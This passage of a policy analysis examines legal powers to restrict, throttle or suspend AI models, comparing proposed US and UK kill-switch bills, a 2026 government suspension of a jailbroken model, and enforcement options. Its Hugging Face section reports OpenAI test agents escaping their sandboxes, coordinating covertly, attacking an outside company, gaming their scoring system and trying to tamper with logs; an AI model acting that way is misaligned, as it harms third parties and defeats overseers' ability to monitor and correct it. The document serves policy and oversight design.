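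Smith also warns that regulation delays access to new models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, so the 7% must have other causes, perhaps including privacy law or commercial priorities. The gap of four percentage points is a better guide to how many more releases stricter rules might delay or block, though other differences between Britain and the EU could explain some of it.

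The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Regulated organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both reports, even for incidents that hadn't yet disrupted a service. Those reports could give AISI evidence of how attackers use models, if the centre passes them on.

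### American measures against Chinese models

The United States also imports models, mostly open-weight ones from China. American companies use them widely, and officials began looking for ways to restrict them after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model scored close to the best American ones and cost much less. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* considers the accusation weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 arrived too late to have had much influence. The dates support him, because the June suspension left ordinary customers with less than three weeks' access to Fable 5 before Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out.

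According to Just Security, officials floated several measures:

- export controls on what American companies could obtain from abroad;
- a national emergency declaration that would restrict dealings involving Chinese models;
- a ban on using the models in government systems;
- disclosure rules, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and informal pressure.

The first idea is odd because these models were entering the country, not leaving it. The third is the easiest, since a government can decide what its own staff use. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and Australia's federal government banned it from federal devices a few days later. Neither ban affected private users.

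Commerce already has a more suitable power under Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019. It can block dealings in information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China, if the dealings pose an undue or unacceptable risk. The order's implementing rules cover the use of a product as well as its sale, and explicitly include artificial intelligence. Commerce normally issues an initial decision, gives the company 30 days to respond, and aims to finish a review within 180 days.

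The department used the rules to ban Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, in June 2024. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers a month later and stop sending updates after about 100 days, which gave existing customers time to switch. A similar order could stop Americans from using Moonshot's hosted service, whereas the June letter to Anthropic could not directly stop them from using an American model.

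The rules would work less well against downloaded weights. An American company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers doesn't need to send data to China or get updates from Moonshot. Commerce would have to show that the weights themselves were dangerous, for example because they contained a backdoor. The order also rests on the emergency economic powers, so Moonshot's American users could invoke the exemption for "informational materials". In 2020, courts blocked an attempt to ban TikTok partly because of that exemption.

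Just Security argues that the United States should require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, whatever country they come from. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs that a model could escape human control. Models that passed could stay on the American market, and the authorities could withdraw one if later tests found a flaw. If Moonshot did steal from Anthropic, the International Trade Commission, which handles unfair import practices, could exclude its product without invoking national security.

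The best evidence for this position is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with an American closed model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A ban based on nationality would have denied the company a tool that helped it. Many American firms agree that access matters. Initially, 179 companies backed a letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. These companies also have a commercial interest in cheap models and light rules.

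China makes foreign and domestic developers submit models for approval before offering them to the public. Its officials check mainly for forbidden content, but the requirement shows that an importing state can make approval a condition of entry.

Supporters of a ban can reply that tests are bad at finding a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, and that a developer under the control of a rival state has more reason to plant one. This is a good argument for keeping Chinese models out of power stations and defence systems, but a much weaker one for stopping a firm from using them to translate invoices on an isolated computer.

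The authorities could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, even if the model failed a test or was banned. On balance, testing every model and adding stricter rules for sensitive uses seems better than a general ban, because testing would also catch a dangerous American model.

### AI laws in four other countries

South Korea and Japan have passed general AI laws, but neither law expressly lets a minister suspend a dangerous model. Canada and Australia have mostly relied on older laws.

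| Country | Power to suspend a model in an AI law | Nearest power in other laws |
|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | No express power, but a minister can order a company to stop breaking the AI Basic Act | The privacy commission can order a company to stop unlawful data processing |
| **Japan** | None | The privacy commission can order a company to stop unlawful data processing |
| **Canada** | None; a proposed power lapsed in January 2025 | The federal privacy commissioner can recommend changes but needs a court for a binding order |
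| **Australia** | None; no general AI statute | A minister can direct operators of critical infrastructure; the online safety regulator can have some apps removed from stores |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. If a company breaks this duty, the science minister can order it to stop or correct the violation. Most violations would be failures to assess or manage a risk, so the natural remedy would be to do the missing work. A minister could try to argue that the company must withdraw the model until that work is done. But the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a frontier developer could easily pay.

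Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a general duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalties for those that refuse.

Canada came closest to a real suspension power. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact" system or offering it to others if there were reasonable grounds to believe the system created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

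Australia's critical infrastructure law gives a minister a power similar to the directions in Britain's bill. The minister can order the operator of a port or power grid to do something or stop doing it, but only after an adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency. The order would again apply to a model's customer, so the developer could still supply everyone else.

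## Drafting a legal power to restrict, throttle or suspend

Norvia's privacy and content laws wouldn't let it suspend a model for helping criminals break into hospitals, so it would need a new law. It could draw on two proposals from 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding clause NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

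Neither is law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the American bill was still in committee in late November, although Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that an AI bill in the next Congress would have to survive a presidential veto.

Eleven other MPs from several parties backed NC12. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the government had not endorsed it. The Commons debated the bill's remaining stages on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and NC12 did not become part of it. Peers revived the idea in September, calling it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch'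 on powerful AI systems*), but the government rejected it within days.

| Clause | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Companies offering AI systems that cost over $100m in computing and earned them at least $500m the year before | Data centres, and AI systems they make available to many people in Britain or to essential services |
| **Trigger** | A "covered incident" has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise of a network that poses a catastrophic risk |
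| **Who decides** | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of State |
| **Measures** | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or a data centre |
| **Controls to build** | Means to stop the model, cut off users and suspend accounts | Shutdown equipment, secure communication channels and regular exercises |
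| **Appeal** | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court; no automatic stay | High Court, at least for enforcement action |
| **Penalties** | Up to $2m a day, or $20m for defying an order | A criminal offence for breaking the rules on controls |
| **Report to parliament** | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |

### Whom the law covers

The Act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing American cloud price. At $3 per chip-hour, a model trained with 40 million chip-hours is covered because the computing costs $120 million. If the price later falls to $2, the same computing costs $80 million, and the developer could argue that the Act no longer applies. Fixing the price at the date of training would avoid this.

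A bigger problem is that the revenue test is ambiguous. A company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the Act would miss almost every new one. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase means all of a company's qualifying AI systems, revenue from Anthropic's older models would probably bring the company within the Act. A court might prefer this broader reading because the narrow one makes the law nearly useless for new releases. The drafters could settle the question by writing "from any covered technology".

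Even the broader reading leaves out new companies. If a start-up with no revenue in 2026 spends $1 billion on a model and releases it in January 2027, the Act wouldn't cover the company until 2028, however many people used the model in 2027.

The Department of Homeland Security could fix some of this when it updates the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology, which the Act requires it to do within 90 days and every year after that. It must consider a model's capabilities, how the developer makes the weights available, national security and the burden on small businesses. It can't change the definition of a covered incident this way.

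Other proposals also count spending, so they would cover a wealthy newcomer before its first sale. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A rival American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would impose duties in stages. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The bill's audit requirements depend partly on the developer's spending over 36 months.

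Norvia should be wary of copying any of these thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, so a developer that only publishes weights may fall outside it. A reseller that runs those weights for Norvian hospitals may earn far less than $500 million. Norvia could instead cover any supplier that offers people in the country a model above a stated level of capability. Its evaluation body would then need to measure the capability of models, at least those close to that level.

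### What counts as an incident

The Act lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down an AI system, or interference with one;
- unintended behaviour by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

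None of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The bill sets a minimum level of harm only for unintended behaviour. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes a loss-of-control scenario as a "risky action", but the bill's text doesn't require any risk. A coding agent that decides to delete a customer's old files could arguably qualify as a loss of control. The Secretary could therefore determine that almost any popular agent had been involved in an incident, and the main limit would be the rule that the response must be proportionate.

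The list is also too narrow, because it doesn't clearly include misuse. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it, the model has done what its user wanted, which may not count as a loss of control. The Act refers to the intentions of developers and operators, not users, so the government could argue that the case is covered because the developer never intended that goal. But that reading would make every successful jailbreak a loss of control, which the sponsors probably didn't mean.

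NC12 handles misuse better. According to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), it would apply when an AI system contributes to a compromise "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it would cover criminals using a model to attack hospitals. The power could be used before a catastrophe happens, but only after some network has been compromised. It therefore couldn't be used against a model whose only known danger is its knowledge of biology.

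### The June suspension under the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the June suspension and the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill's text doesn't clearly cover either.

In June, the Commerce Department acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. There was no public evidence that criminals had used this jailbreak. The researchers were probably red-teaming or doing structured testing, so what Fable 5 did for them wouldn't count as a covered incident. If somebody had used the jailbreak for a real attack, the Secretary could have acted, but only by treating misuse as a loss of control.

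To issue an order under the bill, the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so the bill would probably not have allowed the June suspension. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the phrase "credible risk" appears only in a passage about the controls that companies might have to build.

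Whether this is a fault depends partly on who was right about Fable 5. The Act would have prevented a damaging mistake if the jailbreak found only minor flaws, as Anthropic believed. But if the jailbreak produced working cyber weapons, the government would have had to wait for an attack under the Act or go back to export law.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test that prompted its models to find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes, or closed test environments, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously thought only one or two agents were responsible.

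These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the evaluator METR published on 26 August. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that within four hours the agents had developed a general way to cheat on the hacking test. The agents then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026). At least one agent refused to take part after deciding that another's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious.

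For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, OpenAI controlled the investigators' access and could redact their report. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version still called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted a law forcing companies to accept investigations after serious incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government some of what the commenter wanted, including the power to demand documents and testimony.

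But the Act may not apply to the break-in, because it excludes structured testing and OpenAI said the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government's best reply is that activity outside the sandbox was not legally part of the test. The Act defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which Hugging Face's servers were not. However, it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could accept either argument.

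The Act also covers only technology that a company offers to others, and the agents ran partly on a model OpenAI had not released. An order might have covered the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the text fits the incident so badly.

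The Act's reporting deadline would also have been too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Even if OpenAI had noticed the attack on the first day, it could have waited until more than a week after the attack ended to report it.

A better exclusion would cover only what happens inside a test. Norvia's law could count any incident in which a system affects a computer, person or organisation outside the test environment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a narrower exclusion, which covers a model's deception of its developer during an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior", but not loss of control, even if it begins in a test. The Act's definition of an incident determines what a company must report, but doesn't itself allow a shutdown.

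### Harm, failed tests and credible risk

A law can allow an order to restrict, throttle or suspend a model after it causes harm, after it fails a test, or when there is a credible risk. Harm is the easiest of these to prove, and an official who must point to ten deaths can't easily invent a pretext for punishing a company. But an order that requires harm comes too late for the victims, and nobody can issue it if the company doesn't report what happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that European and American reporting rules could miss incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and cites two others from May and June 2026 that came to light only later.

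If a failed test triggers the power, the government can act earlier and developers can know in advance what counts as failing. Members of Congress have proposed several versions. An earlier bill would have banned the deployment of any covered model whose developer didn't take part in government testing, with penalties of at least $1 million a day (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private organisations would check the most powerful models. If one of them found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

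OpenAI's proposal requires CAISI to test models before release but doesn't let it block them, and a developer can go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes that CAISI's capacity to keep up limits how strong such a requirement can be. This limit would matter even more in a country with a small evaluation body. Tests can also miss dangers when elicitation is weak or the model recognises that it is being tested, and somebody may find a new jailbreak the day after a model passes.

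A credible-risk trigger would cover that jailbreak and dangers lawmakers didn't predict. The EU's Article 93 uses a similar test, "serious and substantiated concern". But such broad wording gives officials more room for error and abuse, and gives companies more to dispute in court.

Norvia probably needs to make credible risk the trigger for using the power, and to define what evidence counts. It could require at least one of a replicated test result, a real incident or an admission by the developer. A rumour from a competitor or a minister's general worry about AI wouldn't be enough.

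The law also needs a standard of proof, which sets how sure the decision-maker must be. British and American lawyers often distinguish "reasonable grounds to believe" from the stricter "more likely than not". Requiring proof that a disaster is more likely than not would be a mistake, because even a 5% chance of losing a hospital network may justify a suspension.

The standard should instead apply to facts about the model. For a first order lasting three days, Norvia could require reasonable grounds to believe that the jailbreak works and gives substantial help with an attack. To extend the order, the authority would have to show that both are more likely than not to be true, and that people could suffer serious harm before the provider fixes the problem.

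### Weighing the cost of stopping a model

Once the facts meet the legal standard, the authority still has to decide whether to act. A simple rule is to suspend a model when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of serious harm if the model stays available, *H* is the part of that harm a suspension would prevent, and *C* is the loss the suspension would cause.

Suppose criminals could use the jailbroken model for a major attack on Norvia's hospitals in the next 14 days, causing $1 billion of harm in damage, lost treatment and lives. A national suspension would prevent only some of this harm, because some attackers would switch to another model or use a VPN. If it prevented 40%, *H* would be $400 million. Suspending the model for 14 days would cost $14 million, mostly in extra hospital staff and lost work elsewhere, so it would be worthwhile if *p* is above 3.5%.

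Norvia could also ask the provider to throttle the model, so that agents run too slowly to be much use in an attack. Suppose this avoids $200 million of the harm and costs $2 million. The table shows the expected benefit of each measure minus its cost.

| Probability of attack | Suspend | Throttle | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | –$12m | –$1m | Do nothing |
| **5%** | +$6m | +$8m | Throttle |
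| **50%** | +$186m | +$98m | Suspend |

If the testers estimate 5%, throttling is slightly better than suspending. But if the true figure is 0.5%, the government should leave the model alone, and if it is 50%, the government should suspend it. Testers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because they would have to guess how many criminals know about the jailbreak and want to attack a hospital.

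Norvia needs to consider all three rows, not just the middle one. If the three probabilities seem equally likely, they average 18.5%, and suspension has an expected benefit of $60 million, compared with $35 million for throttling. Uncertainty in both directions favours stronger action here because the worst case is so expensive. The result would change if the authority had good reason to think the high figure very unlikely.

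A short suspension can also give testers time to learn more about the risk. Two days would cost about $2 million and let them repeat the jailbreak on a copy of a hospital network. Norvia could then use a better estimate to decide whether to restore the model, throttle it or extend the suspension.

Critics could object that this arithmetic can justify almost any suspension. If a suspension had about a 1 in 70,000 chance of avoiding a trillion dollars of harm, it would be worth spending $14 million on, and nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably. This is a good reason to keep the rules about evidence separate from the calculation, so that an authority can't use a very large value of *H* in place of a repeated test.

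The calculation must also include the people a model protects. Hugging Face, for example, used a model to analyse the July break-in. If a suspension stops defenders from using a model but attackers still have a substitute, *H* could be negative.

### Who decides and what they can order

The American bill gives the decision to the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, but doesn't need a test result or a written technical opinion. Norvia could require its evaluation body to provide a written opinion within 24 hours. Norvia should also name one minister and one deputy, so that ministries don't wait for each other.

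An order under the Act can require any action proportionate to the incident. The actions suggested in the text are stopping the model, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. Suspending accounts is useful because a few hundred people may be using a jailbreak while millions use the model harmlessly.

Companies would have to build the means to do these things in advance. Lieu's office describes throttling as one of the required abilities, but under the text, the Secretary only has to *consider* requiring it. The same optional list includes disabling one capability and moving essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Norvia should make all of these compulsory for large suppliers, because a minister who cannot throttle a model or switch off its hacking tools may have to choose between shutting it down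 completely and doing nothing.

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. But the Act sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restoring a model. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that decisions to block or release a model should be "time-bound and reversible". NC12 is better on this point because a data centre could resume work once it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Norvia could let an order lapse after 14 days unless the authority renewed it with new evidence.

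The British government objected mainly that the same models would remain available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly thinks that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without providers' cooperation, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). Both objections hold for an attacker abroad, but a national order can still protect a hospital from a model that the hospital itself uses, for example one that follows instructions hidden in a letter. NC12 had a narrower problem, because it was written around data centres and a hosted American model may not run in a British one.

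### Appeals, penalties and reports

Under the Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary does not decide in that time, the request fails. The company can also file a case in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline for deciding it. The order stays in force during reconsideration, and the Act does not automatically pause it when the company goes to court.

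This makes sense for the first few days of an emergency, but a wrongly suspended company could lose months of business. Norvia could give a judge seven days to confirm or cancel an order, and let the judge hold part of the hearing in private if the evidence would help attackers.

NC12 mentions compensation, which could make a minister more careful and reassure a cooperative company. But the clause expressly offers relief in the High Court only after officials have used force, for example by closing a data centre they suspect of breaking the rules. A company that obeyed an order at once might therefore find it harder to get compensation than one that resisted.

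The Act's largest penalty, $20 million a day, is small relative to a large developer's revenue. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so it could defy an order and keep more than four-fifths of its revenue. The government must also hold a hearing before it imposes the penalty. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat because a company that disobeys a court risks much more than a fine. Norvia could set penalties as a share of worldwide revenue, though a large developer might then prefer to leave such a small market.

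Both proposals require a report to the legislature. The American report must explain the decision, name the company and list the actions ordered, but the Secretary could send it a year later. NC12 gives the minister seven days to report and requires reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. It also requires a separate report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. The short deadline is worth copying because it makes the minister write down the reasons while the evidence is fresh.

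### Speech, due process and delegation

In the United States, a company could argue that an order violates its right to free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people use a model to write, but probably not the model's weights. Its view of weights draws on a 1990s encryption case in which an appeals court declined to treat object code, which only instructs a machine, as speech. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could settle the question.

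Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", where the government stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for models if it has enough procedural safeguards, but think a ban on publishing AI research would need proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the constitutional status of weights unclear but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

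The usual protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The government can hold a film back only briefly, and it must go to court itself and get a quick decision. The AI Kill Switch Act provides none of these protections, because the company has to sue and the order can last indefinitely. The government could reply that stopping a malfunctioning machine is not censorship. That argument is convincing for an agent attacking a network, but less so for a chatbot that millions of people use to write.

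Due process, the right to a fair procedure, is probably a smaller obstacle. American courts often allow the government to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk negligible for a licensing scheme, but advise lawmakers to define what right a developer has to release a model and when that right begins.

Courts may limit how much power a legislature can delegate to officials. American courts expect Congress to authorise major new powers clearly, and the Act would do so for emergency shutdowns. The power to redefine each year which companies and models the Act covers is more open to challenge, though the Act lists factors to consider. Narrower limits would be safer in court but harder to keep up to date. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rule-making is already too slow for AI.

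### Preventing political misuse

A minister could also use the power to punish a company or favour its competitor. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic shows why people worry about this. After the company refused to let the Pentagon put Claude to "all lawful uses", the President ordered every federal agency to stop using it, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

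Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression (Londono, 2026, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*). Tori Noble and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, call the administration's approach haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst (Noble and McSherry, 2026, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*).

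Supporters of a statute can reply that the government already uses such power without one. ARI (2026) writes that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A law with a published trigger would give courts a standard for reviewing these decisions, but only if it replaced the older powers. Nothing in the AI Kill Switch Act stops the Commerce Department from sending another "is informed" letter, so an official who couldn't meet the Act's trigger might use export law again. A clause making the new law the only way to suspend a model on safety grounds would prevent this.

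Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a power with more safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that qualified third parties should test models for risks from cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate these dangers. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to protections against favouritism. Axios reported the proposal on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), two days before the government cut off Anthropic's models.

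Anthropic's framework suggests several ways to limit such a power. The law could require the agency to seek a court order for every measure except temporary ones in an emergency. It could also allow the agency to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious danger, rather than on its own view of the risk. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

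The last of these rules would be valuable in any country. In June, it would have required the government to explain why it suspended Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5.

Forbidding the agency to use its own judgement is riskier. If a jailbreak appeared after an evaluator had approved a model, the agency might have to wait for a new evaluation while people used the jailbreak. Evaluators might also hesitate to report a danger if their income depended on developers. Anthropic would benefit from strict limits on the agency and can afford tests that are too expensive for a small competitor, though neither fact makes its proposal wrong. Norvia could let its authority act on its own evidence for three days, and require a judge's approval and an outside evaluator's opinion for anything longer.

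## Carrying out a suspension order

After a Norvian minister signs a suspension order, someone has to stop the model from answering. The developer can do this most precisely, but a foreign developer may refuse or be slow. Norvia would then have to rely on domestic companies, each of which controls only part of the route between the model and its users.

### Who can stop a hosted model

The speeds below are rough estimates for companies that cooperate.

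| Who | What they can stop | Can Norvia enforce an order? | Likely speed | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | The model everywhere, or for chosen accounts | Only if it has local assets or wants to keep the market | Minutes to hours | VPNs and foreign accounts, if the block is national |
| **Cloud host** | The model on its own service | Usually, through a local subsidiary | Minutes to hours | The developer's own service; another host |
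| **Data-centre operator** | Everything on particular servers | Yes, if the building is in Norvia | Minutes | Servers elsewhere take over |
| **App stores** | New downloads and updates | Usually, through a local subsidiary | Hours to days | Installed apps; the website |
| **Internet providers** | Connections from Norvia to known addresses | Yes | Hours to days | VPNs; software that runs abroad |
| **Business customers** | Their own use | Yes | Minutes to weeks | Staff use personal accounts |

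The June suspension gives some idea of how quickly a developer can cut off access to a model. In *13th June 2026*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute until it stopped answering. He lost access at 9:59 p.m. Washington time, four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. Anthropic needed part of that time to read the order and decide how to comply, so cutting off access probably took much less time.

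Cloud hosts and business customers had to act too. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), Fable 5 also became unavailable on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. GitHub suspended it the same day throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept the other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). If a developer has no office in Norvia but its cloud host does, it may be best to address the suspension order to the host.

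Data-centre operators are a poor choice to receive most suspension orders. They often can't see which models their tenants run, and cutting the power would stop every other service on the same servers. The provider could still send users' requests to another site.

Internet providers can block a service's name or network address. But many cloud services share addresses, so blocking one may also cut off unrelated websites. Blocking can also miss business use completely. If the hospitals' referral software runs on a server in Ireland, that server contacts the model directly, and no Norvian internet provider sees the connection.

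Business customers can quickly stop using a suspended model if they know which of their systems rely on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the June order, advises companies to search for internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that call the model. Some products switch to the newest model automatically, so a company may be using a suspended model it never chose.

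A customer can't stop the model itself. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says some companies are therefore asking suppliers for shutdown rights in their contracts. Norvia's hospitals could ask for the same rights, though the supplier might have no more control over the model than the hospitals do.

### From slower answers to a full shutdown

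The mildest measure is a rate limit. Suppose a provider allows each account a million tokens a day. An attack that needs 50 million tokens, like the long agent runs in Norvia's budget, would take 50 days. A doctor who uses 5,000 tokens per referral could still process 200 a day, though a hospital network would need a higher limit. A criminal could divide the work among 50 accounts, so the provider should also look for accounts that share a payment card, device or pattern of use.

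A provider can also switch off a single capability, such as browsing the internet or running code on the provider's servers, usually by changing a setting. This won't stop customers from using their own software to run commands that the model writes. To prevent that, the provider needs a filter that recognises dangerous requests or answers.

Anthropic eventually used a filter to deal with the Fable 5 jailbreak. According to Search Engine Journal, it trained a classifier to block the reported behaviour and sent blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. It warned that the filter might also block harmless coding and debugging. A filter is much less disruptive than a shutdown, but somebody has to build and test it, so it may not be ready on the first day.

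Suspending particular accounts is useful when few people know a jailbreak. The provider can search recent conversations for the jailbreak and close the accounts that used it. Anthropic's 30-day data retention for Fable 5 makes this search possible. GitHub notes that Copilot's other Claude models ran without any data retention, so a provider would have no past conversations from those models to search. Offenders may also open new accounts unless the provider temporarily checks new customers more carefully.

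If these measures aren't enough, the provider can block users in a particular country, identifying them by connection location and billing address. It can also move everyone back to an older version if that version is safer and the provider has enough computers to run it for the extra users. A full shutdown is the simplest to carry out and protects against jailbreaks that testers haven't found yet, but it does the most damage to people who depend on the model.

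### When a provider can't tell users apart

The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The information a provider normally holds is little help in establishing a user's citizenship. A network address shows roughly where a person is, and a payment card shows where a bank issued it. Citizenship is even harder to establish for people who use the model through a business customer, because one company's account may serve thousands of employees, and its software may send requests on behalf of people unknown to the provider.

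Identity checks would have been slow and incomplete. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June so that it could ask some users for a driving licence or passport, but considered this unlikely to bring Fable 5 back. A driving licence doesn't normally prove citizenship. A foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder could be given access, because the holder may be a permanent US resident, whom export law treats much like a citizen.

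Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If a check wrongly approved 1% of 100 million foreign users, a million people would have access that the order forbade. A cautious company would probably still switch the model off for everyone, and the government may have been willing to accept that.

The training company QA points out, in a sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, that blocking by location is simpler than blocking by nationality. A list of approved organisations is simpler too. The government used one for the partial return of Mythos 5, so Anthropic didn't have to check each person's citizenship.

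Norvia should therefore define who a suspension order covers using categories that the provider already records, such as billing country, account type or a list of customer numbers. Before signing the order, Norvia should ask the provider whether it can apply those categories and how many people the order would wrongly block or miss. A 15-minute call could prevent the provider from shutting the model down worldwide to comply with a national order.

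### Stopping a training job or a public service

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company controls models from training to public release. Its research computers now have a central stopping system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

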